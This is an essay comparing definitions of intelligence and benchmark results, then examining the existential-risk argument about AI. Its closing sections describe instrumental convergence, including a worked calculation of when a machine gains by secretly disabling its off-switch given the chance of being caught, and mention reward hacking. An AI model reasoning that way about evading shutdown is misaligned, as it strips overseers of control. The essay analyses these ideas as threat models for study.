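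Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward, which we calculate by multiplying the reward for each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An outcome that nobody included adds nothing to the sum. The standard mathematical framework also assumes that the world will work the same way after training as it did during training.

Training on a closed problem can even make a system more fragile. A delivery robot might look at the river before it crosses a bridge, which takes two seconds. If the river never floods in training, looking only lowers the robot's reward slightly, so training will tend to remove the habit. The robot will then be slightly faster but much less prepared for a flood. Lehman and colleagues compare this kind of failure with the mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to financial models based on the false assumption that risky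 loans would not all fail together.

Evolution keeps producing different kinds of organism without working from a list of possible outcomes. Lehman and colleagues treat each kind as a bet about how to survive, and the kinds that fail die out. The organisms also keep changing the test they face. Tall trees, for example, created an opportunity for giraffes. Lehman's group calls this strategy "diversify-and-filter" and contrasts it with machine learning's usual approach, "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect the problems they expect and train one system to solve them.

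Lehman and colleagues' main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It had never encountered anything like its new home, but it spread rapidly and clogged water pipes. By contrast, in January 2025 they thought it extremely ambitious to train a self-driving car only in the United States and expect it to drive in Britain. People who learned to drive in the United States regularly manage this.

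The mussel is less impressive once we account for selection. Ballast tanks carry many species, and we rarely hear about those that die on arrival. Choosing the zebra mussel is like reporting the best of a hundred test scores. Most of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so much of evolution's robustness belongs to life as a whole rather than to any one species. A fair comparison would be between one trained model and a typical species, or between the whole AI industry and all of life. The industry also diversifies and filters to some extent, because companies release different systems, users discover unexpected failures, and developers use those failures to improve the next version.

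The idea of Knightian uncertainty is disputed. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction and said that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. But this doesn't solve the practical problem, because a robot could assign a small probability to "something unforeseen" and still have no way to choose what to do when it happened.

Language models also fit the description of a closed problem less well than game-playing programs do. Developers fixed the scoring rule for pretraining, but they didn't limit the text to situations they had foreseen. Millions of authors wrote about whatever happened to them, including floods, bankruptcies and inventions they hadn't expected. A model may learn from this text how people deal with surprises, but it may still fail to use what it has learned when something truly new happens after its training ends.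 Lehman and colleagues focus on reinforcement learning, though they think much of their criticism applies to other kinds of training. They consider it optimistic to expect larger networks to become robust to the unknown as a by-product of methods that assume the unknown away.

However, they would not accept the sceptic's conclusion. They say that they are not sceptical of machine intelligence, and that nothing prevents machine learning from adopting more of evolution's approach. Their proposed remedies include artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, and open-ended algorithms, which keep generating new challenges instead of solving a fixed set. They think that in current training, people specify too much of the problem in advance and leave too little to search.

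## Do current systems meet the main definitions of intelligence?

If being developed through trial and error doesn't settle whether a model is intelligent, we have to compare its abilities with a definition of intelligence. Public claims often leave out this comparison. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said he personally thought so. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test, and researchers have never agreed on a test.

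Proposed definitions of intelligence differ in whether they judge a system by its results, by how much effort it needs to learn, or by its method. The sceptical claim that machine learning is trial and error rather than intelligence is much stronger under some of these definitions than others.

### Achieving goals in many environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a reward. For a chess program, the environment consists of the board, the rules and the opponent.

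They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
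- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no short description.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

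There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 would say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

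The weights favour breadth over specialised skill. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so half the reward in the first adds far more to the score than all of it in the second. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but gets a very low score because it plays only chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple trial-and-error learner, which records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

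The formula doesn't depend on how an agent works or where it came from. If one team designed an agent by hand and another found an identical agent by drawing parameters at random, both agents would have the same Υ. Luck on a single test wouldn't raise Υ, because V is an average over everything that could happen.

Legg and Hutter remark that trying a vast number of solutions until one works may need hardly any intelligence. But their formula limits what an agent can gain from its environment, not how much it computes. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. Before it acts, it considers every environment consistent with its observations and every possible future in each one, which no real computer could do. AIXI is an exhaustive search, although it searches through predictions instead of trying every action in the world.

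The formula's main drawback is that nobody can calculate it, because no general method can find the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore proposed a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weight given to each environment also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language might make one environment's description 20 bits longer and leave another's unchanged, which would shift their relative weights by a factor of about a million.

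Some economists and statisticians would reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but not weighting those environments by simplicity. The choice matters a great deal because the environments people care about most, such as a hospital or a courtroom, are so complex that they would get almost no weight.

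So we can't say what Υ is for Claude, or for a person. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well, since much of the human brain specialises in information from human senses. Current models do achieve goals in a far wider range of environments than Deep Blue did. Their fixed parameters don't disqualify them, because the definition allows an agent to base each action on everything it has seen so far. But the definition sets no minimum score for counting as intelligent, and a sceptic can't use it to distinguish "real" intelligence from a sufficiently broad ability to get results.

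### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which gives sceptics a better argument. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

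Skill alone tells us little about the learner because developers can buy it. They can build in knowledge of a task, or supply so much practice that hardly anything in the final test is new. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's measure is the average, over a range of tasks, of

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The numerator is larger when the situations in the test differ more from those in training. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

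In an interview, Chollet said that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which quotes the remark, is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. A retired surgeon who now learns slowly might still seem intelligent because of what she understands.

Language models look inefficient by this standard. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture contained 5.9 trillion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for ten hours a day would read about 4.4 billion words in 80 years, roughly a thousandth as much. But a person also starts with knowledge that evolution built into the brain. A model also uses the same pretraining for thousands of skills, so it is unclear how much of that experience to count against each one.

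Chollet's ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem by measuring how well a system handles tasks it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and counting. After systems beat the first version by using more computing power, the second version made that approach harder, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24 per cent, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

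Trial and error played a large part in that competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found more than a thousandfold difference in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy, so by Chollet's definition those systems are not equally intelligent.

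### GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by acting, then plan a way to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen, compared with the number that people need. A system that tries every possible action may eventually finish, but it will score badly.

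When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent on another harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations to keep them within the model's length limit.

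Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the other harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the settings, which keep the model's reasoning and compress its history. Some of the low scores earlier in the year therefore resulted from the harness discarding information.

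The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. But when models are compared with people, the other harness seems closer to the conditions under which the people played, since players remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to manage without the extra features.

ARC Prize drew the human baseline from about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished, so people who gave up don't make it easier. With the preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. Brute-force methods still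 do, but leading models now tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

This result counts heavily against one version of the sceptical claim. However much trial and error went into its training, the finished model needed less than people did to learn these games. In a separate experiment where Astra could run code, it also used a programming language supplied by people to write its own tools, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and patrols.

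ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have a narrow format and fixed aims, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Running a business differs because customers are unpredictable and the owner has to choose the aims.

Counting actions also leaves out other resources included in Chollet's definition. Neither the experience a model gained in training nor the computing power it uses affects its score. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity, while testing Astra cost thousands of dollars. Developers can also train models on the public games or on similar invented ones. The scored games are hidden, so a model can't memorise their solutions, but it may have had far more practice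 at this kind of game than the human players had.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that a test this specific may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Conversely, it argues that a system could know more than an educated adult and still do badly at ARC's unfamiliar tasks. This fit the models of June 2026 reasonably well, but Astra's results have weakened the argument.

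PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of AI performance. Neither the companies nor ARC Prize appears to have published ARC-AGI-3 scores for these newer models.

### Counting failures

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use trial and error to measure intelligence. Their "Survival Game" counts the wrong answers a system gives before it reaches the right one, and fewer wrong answers count as more intelligence. They compare this to natural selection, where a species survives if some of its members solve a problem before all of them have died.

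The average can hide occasional disasters, so Zhan and colleagues also look at how the failures vary. They describe the chance of exactly x failures, when x is large, by a power law,

P(x) ∝ 1/x^α.

A larger α means that long runs of failure are rarer. To get the average number of failures, we multiply each x by its probability and add the results. The terms shrink like 1/x^(α−1), and their sum is finite only if α is greater than 2. The variance involves x², so it is finite only if α is greater than 3. This gives three levels:

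- Limited, with α up to 2: the average and the variance are both infinite.
- Capable, with α above 2 and up to 3: the average is finite but the variance is infinite.
- Autonomous, with α above 3: both are finite, so the system finds answers reliably enough to work without supervision.

On handwritten digits, a simple linear model was rated Limited, a basic neural network was rated Capable, and a convolutional network, whose design suits images, came close to Autonomous. All three learned from the same data, so the measure separates systems by what they learned rather than by whether they were trained.

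Zhan and colleagues tested systems in early 2025 and found that most were Limited on harder tasks involving images, search and language. They extrapolated from the effect of size and estimated that a language model would need 10²⁶ parameters to become Autonomous at general tasks. The chips to hold it would cost 40 million times Apple's market value. Such a model would be 100 trillion times as large as one with a trillion parameters, so even a small error in the trend would change the estimate enormously. The estimate also assumes that nothing improves except size.

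The measure is harsher than its labels suggest, because it can rate both blind guessing and a much better system as Limited. Zhan and colleagues say that a Limited system is comparable to one that blindly tries every answer, but an "infinite" average number of failures is an idealisation, since a real task has a finite number of answers. For example, a task might have 1,000 possible answers and a system might score α = 1.7, about the best value they found on their harder image tasks. If the power law holds throughout, the system will fail about 12 times on average when its first guess is wrong, while blind guessing would fail about 500 times.

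The level also doesn't measure how often the first answer is right. A model that is right on the first try in 99 cases out of 100 can still be Limited if the last case goes badly enough. This standard may make sense for a self-driving car, but it's odd for a mathematician, because a mathematician can abandon a problem.

A more basic problem with the language results is that Zhan and colleagues did not let the models try, fail and try again. They took each model's ranking of possible answers and counted how many came before a reference answer, which on many tasks was written by a person. A correct proof that differed from the reference would count as a failure. They assume that the number of attempts needed to reach the reference is proportional to the number needed to reach any correct answer, and they acknowledge that they haven't checked this. A ranking also gives the model no chance to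 learn from its mistakes, which is what makes trial and error useful.

We therefore can't tell from these results whether a late-2026 model is Autonomous. But the idea behind the measure is useful because it quantifies Newell and Simon's point that an intelligent problem-solver needs fewer tries.

### The dispute in Nature

Chen's group and its critics disagree about whether performing well across many tasks is enough to count as intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that current models already have human-level general intelligence. In the longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this case rests largely on test results, including success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

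They first object that such results are too narrow. Earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg and Hutter's, required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, not success on a chosen set of tests. They add that a much weaker program, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. In medicine, they cite models that kept answering questions correctly after researchers removed information needed for the answer, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. The original scores would therefore be a poor guide to the models' performance in a clinic.

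They also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weaker support because companies can take years to reorganise around a useful technology, and the studies mostly describe or predict the effects of models that are now out of date.

The second objection, from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, is that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show that a model has the right ones. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons reasoned about people as we do. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but people tended to withhold judgement when there was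 little evidence, while the models remained confident.

Both examples suggest that one kind of success is poor evidence of intelligence. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw, because a wide enough range of behaviour can still be good evidence. We can expose the pigeon's limits by giving it other tasks, and the researchers found the models' overconfidence by looking at more of their behaviour. We also judge other people by their behaviour, since we rarely examine their brains.

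Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence depends only on what an agent achieves. A statistical approximation that achieved enough in enough environments would be intelligent by that standard, whatever its inner workings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can consistently use the definition to argue that current models aren't general enough, but they need a different one to argue that statistical approximation can't count as intelligence.

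Marcus has accepted a behavioural test elsewhere. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten difficult tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. After Astra's release, Marcus estimated that it might complete one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The test challenges the claim that AGI has arrived more clearly than the phrase "statistical approximation" does, because a future model could pass or fail it.

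The phrase "trial and error against human-written tests" also doesn't describe the procedure a model uses. It applies equally well to the small network that learned a general method for clock-face addition.

### Tao's distinction between cleverness and intelligence

In a December 2025 post, the mathematician Terence Tao came closer to the sceptical claim than any other leading scientist has. He doubted that current tools could produce anything like genuine AGI, but he thought that a weaker "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real, which he defined as "the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems via somewhat ad hoc means". Those means might be random, reliant on brute force, fallible, impossible to interpret, or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. Tao wrote that the results therefore wouldn't count as the product of true intelligence, though strict checking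 could make them very useful.

Tao had co-written the study of AlphaEvolve's work on 67 mathematical problems, and his description suits that system. He compared the disappointment of learning how AI gets its results to that of learning how a magician did a trick. He suggested that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, so we assume a clever answer came from an intelligent source. AI tools, however, can have much more of one than the other.

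This argument is better than the simple sceptical claim because it concerns how the finished tools solve problems, not just how they were trained. It also allows for a great deal of future success. But the post doesn't define true intelligence. Human mathematicians also try things that fail and reuse tricks they learned from others, so we need to know how much of this would rule out true intelligence. The comparison with a magic trick is also imperfect. Learning the magician's method shows us that nobody was really sawed in half, whereas learning how a machine found a correct proof doesn't make the proof any less correct.

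In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Klowden and Tao were less definite about what counts as intelligence. They wrote that deep conjectures were still beyond a completely autonomous AI. They expected AI to help mathematicians a great deal with such problems soon, but they would hesitate to call that help "genuinely intelligent thought". However, they thought the success of these error-prone methods was a reason to reconsider what intelligence is and how to measure it.

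Klowden and Tao also recalled that people treated chess as a good test of intelligence until machines won by mechanically exploring moves, and then largely abandoned the test. They asked whether we would have to move the goalposts again. Dropping chess was reasonable, because Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without being able to do anything else. The same argument is less convincing when one system does well at chess, programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games.

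Mathematical results from the following months bear on one part of their argument. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. If even a few of the deeper results in the company's 722 later manuscripts hold up when checked, it will no longer be safe to say that AI systems cannot solve such problems without human help. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a less clear example because it was joint work.

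Proving more theorems can't by itself show that a system is intelligent in Tao's sense, because a system that is only clever can also solve hard problems. We would also need to know how the system found the proofs. A proof that applies known techniques in a lucky order fits his description of cleverness, while one that introduces an idea other mathematicians can use elsewhere fits it much less well. We can't tell which kind the Riemann proof is until someone explains the ideas in it.

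Klowden and Tao suggest the more practical test of whether the creator can coherently explain and defend the process that led to the work. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed a simple version of this test when it misdescribed how it had added two numbers. That was an old and fairly small model, and people also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking. But the test has an advantage over counting theorems, because a program that found a proof through a lucky search could pass a proof checker without being able to answer a mathematician's questions.

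### The definitions compared

| Definition or test | What counts | Verdict on systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Much broader than earlier programs, but nobody can calculate a score and there is no pass mark |
| Chollet | Learning new skills from little prior knowledge and experience | Unsettled, because it is unclear how to count pretraining |
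| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions needed to learn unfamiliar games | Astra matches or beats people with OpenAI's memory features, but scores 62.7 per cent on the standard harness |
| Zhan and colleagues | Few failures before success, with limited variation | Most early-2025 systems failed on complex tasks, which doesn't settle the matter for newer ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad human-level performance | Already intelligent, in their view |
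| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable competence from suitable processes | Not generally intelligent, in their view |
| Tao | More than ad hoc problem-solving, with no exact definition | Clever but not truly intelligent, as of December 2025 |

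## What kind of intelligence do existential-risk arguments assume?

Most people who fear AI care little whether GPT-6 Astra is truly intelligent or only clever, in Tao's sense. They worry about what a machine could do, such as taking over a power grid, even if it did so with ad hoc tricks.

### Definitions by ability

One of the earliest versions of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

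Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to control it. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that such machines might create a utopia or exterminate humanity, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

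Good had little doubt that the machine would need a physical representation of meaning, like the one he thought the brain has, and he expected its designers to need a better understanding of human thought. Today's sceptics agree with him on this point. But his argument that one machine leads to a better one depends only on the machine's skill at design. A machine that designed better machines without understanding any meaning would start the same process.

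Later writers mostly left meaning out of their definitions of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, takes intelligence to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" (means-ends reasoning is working out which actions lead to a goal). He even allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, says in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives a similar criterion, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences.

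The best-known recent statement of AI's existential risk is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025) illustrates prediction with our expectation that the sun will rise in the east, and steering with following directions to a destination. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book concludes that if anyone builds superhuman AI, we will lose control of it by default.

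On the book's website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that a good way to score a prediction is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Language models are scored this way in pretraining, so the pretraining loss measures part of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by intelligence, although predicting the next word of a weather report is easier than predicting the weather.

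None of these definitions requires consciousness. Whether they require understanding depends on what we mean by it. A machine that can work out what will happen if someone cuts a particular cable needs a usable model of the electricity supply, but it doesn't need to experience anything. People who fear AI can therefore agree with a sceptic who says that AI systems have no inner sense of what words mean, but not with one who says that the systems can't predict and plan in unfamiliar situations, because their argument depends on that ability.

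Writers on risk don't always keep to one definition of intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks, a general quantity measured on a single scale, and the skill at prediction and planning described above. Evidence that a model has one of these may not be evidence that it has another. Higher marks on an anatomy exam, for example, are weak evidence that a model can carry out a month-long plan.

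### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky tried to make "steering" measurable in two posts from 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from the fact that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would give you a working car. The smaller the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process reaches, the more powerful the process. He expresses this in bits:

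optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million possible combinations. If only one combination works, opening the lock represents log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If ten worked, opening it would represent about 16.6 bits. Each halving of the number of working combinations adds one bit.

Each extra bit on this scale doubles the number of random guesses needed to reach a target. A 20-bit target takes about a million guesses, and a 100-bit target takes about 10³⁰, which would last 40 trillion years at a billion guesses a second. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky points out that most optimisation produces results far less probable than one in a trillion. For example, you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

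The number of bits depends on the starting point, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls a default distribution, such as what we expect to happen if the agent does nothing. RandOpt's best guess out of 5,000 represents about 12 bits if the default is a random change to a pretrained model. If the default is a model with random parameters, the total also includes the bits from pretraining. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M, converted to this scale, is about 1.2 billion bits. This is an upper limit because the estimate counts only near-copies of Pythia as good enough.

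We also need to know which outcomes the system prefers. Otherwise, we could claim that a powerful mind wanted any sequence of 30 coin tosses, since each exact sequence has a chance of about one in a billion. Yudkowsky argues that we should attribute goals to a system only if doing so improves our predictions. It does for Deep Blue, because we can predict that it will win a game much more easily than we can predict its moves. He admits that we can't calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

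### Why efficiency and breadth count too

A thief who tries every combination and a locksmith who feels the mechanism both open the lock, so both score 20 bits of optimisation power. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that if we ignore the resources used, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing optimisation power by those resources. If the thief needs 500,000 tries on average and the locksmith needs 50, the locksmith is 10,000 times as efficient. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards for the same reason, even though it produced butterflies, which people can't yet build.

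Yudkowsky also requires breadth, since a program that only opens locks or plays chess has little influence over anything else. His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". His *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes an older definition by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that also stresses speed. They described intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space.

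These definitions partly support the sceptic's view, because they rank brute force low. Efficiency also affects how dangerous a system is. Unlike a failed proof, a failed break-in can set off an alarm, so a system that needed a million attempts at every crime would probably be stopped early. It would be very reassuring if trained models could act only by blind trial and error, but the sceptic's claim is about training, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games show that a wasteful search can produce a system that needs little trial and error of its own.

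A sceptic might say that training should count against a system too, and Yudkowsky's definition allows for this. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, we can divide by the resources a system needs or by the optimisation that went into making it. The second option makes language models look less intelligent, much as Chollet's definition does, but it doesn't make them less capable. For an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, Yudkowsky thinks the relevant idea is a powerful optimisation process. He writes that if an AI kills everyone, "you are still dead" even if someone calls it mechanical and "not really intelligent".

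*Measuring Optimization Power* also suggests why people are slow to call such systems intelligent. When a program solves a thousand problems, we tend to be impressed once, by the people who wrote it, rather than by each solution. Deep Blue's programmers did their work before the match, but the program still had to find a good move in every position.

### The argument in steps

Putting Bostrom's points together with the assumptions they need gives roughly this argument:

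1. Some AI system will be better than people at predicting and planning in most areas that matter for power, such as science, business, persuasion and computer security.
2. It will pursue goals that persist over time and across situations.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the system will have a reason to gain power and to stop people from interfering.
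5. People will fail to stop it.

No step in the argument is about how the system was made. The sceptical claim refutes the argument only if training on scores can't produce something that one of the steps requires.

The claim that machine learning is just trial and error against human-written tests is most likely to succeed against the assumption that AI systems will be capable across a wide range of tasks. If training produced only systems that pass the tests used to select them and fail everywhere else, nobody would need to fear them, however high their scores. So it matters whether scores reflect skills that carry over to new problems.

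It could also undermine the step about persistent goals. A search that rewards useful behaviour might produce something like Hubinger's bottle cap, which does its job without pursuing a goal. The argument requires behaviour that stays consistent for longer than a single answer, but it doesn't strictly require a learned optimiser, because a system that behaved as if it pursued a goal across enough situations would be just as dangerous.

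The sceptical claim strengthens the part of the argument about conflicting goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. We may call this irrational, but he could be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

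The orthogonality thesis is only that high intelligence can be combined with strange goals, so it doesn't show that any real AI will have bad goals. Training on scores is a reason to worry that an AI might, because it reinforces reward hacking whenever the checker can't distinguish it from doing the task as intended. A sceptic about machine intelligence and someone worried about an AI's goals would both say that a high score shows only that the system is good at getting that score.

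Bostrom argues that power is useful for almost any goal, an idea he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples of useful intermediate goals include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it can disable the switch without anyone noticing, its chance rises to 90 per cent.

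But if tampering with the switch carries a 50 per cent chance that someone will catch the machine and shut it down, its chance of success falls to 45 per cent. With these numbers, tampering improves its chance of success only if the risk of getting caught is below 20 per cent. Whether a machine has a reason to resist people therefore depends on how likely it is to get caught.

Bostrom accepts limits like this. An agent that can't easily get resources, or that has equally powerful rivals, may have little to gain from seeking more. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may not need to become more intelligent itself. But he argues that an agent with a modest goal may still keep gathering resources. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could do so to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with its goals.

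Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun have argued that people wrongly attribute a drive to dominate to machines. According to *The Selfish Machine*, they reason that natural selection gave humans such drives and that AI systems won't have evolved that way. Instrumental convergence is one reply, since the machine in the example would benefit from disabling its switch even without a drive to dominate. Anyone who says that AI training is just like evolution also can't easily use Zador and LeCun's objection. But training selects for something different, because a model doesn't have to survive or reproduce to get a good score.

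### Does intelligence bring power?

Many critics of the risk argument attack its last step. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence means steering the world, a superintelligence can steer the world by definition. This is a fair warning, but the definition doesn't settle whether the systems that companies are building will become intelligent in that sense.

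In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains. By that standard, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people work together. Physicists, for example, don't run the world, and training a model to write excellent code doesn't give it a government's legitimacy.

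The Stalin example works less well against the more careful definitions. Legg and Hutter average performance over many environments, so Stalin's score would include situations where he had no secret police. Yudkowsky divides performance by the resources used, and a dictator uses a great many. But Patel's point about the source of power doesn't depend on the definition, and is a good reason not to assume that the best scientist would win a struggle for control.

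One reader replied to Patel that an AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of nearly identical copies could work towards the same goals. Human groups need leaders with authority partly because their members want different things. The reader assumes that the copies would share goals and coordinate, but neither is certain. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. That scenario doesn't require a lone mastermind, but people could still lose control of the economy.

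Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, October 2026) that other bottlenecks matter more than intelligence. His example is the Manhattan Project, which cost almost $2 billion. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of that, while plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. If a machine had done all the work at Los Alamos for free, the project would still have cost 96 per cent as much.

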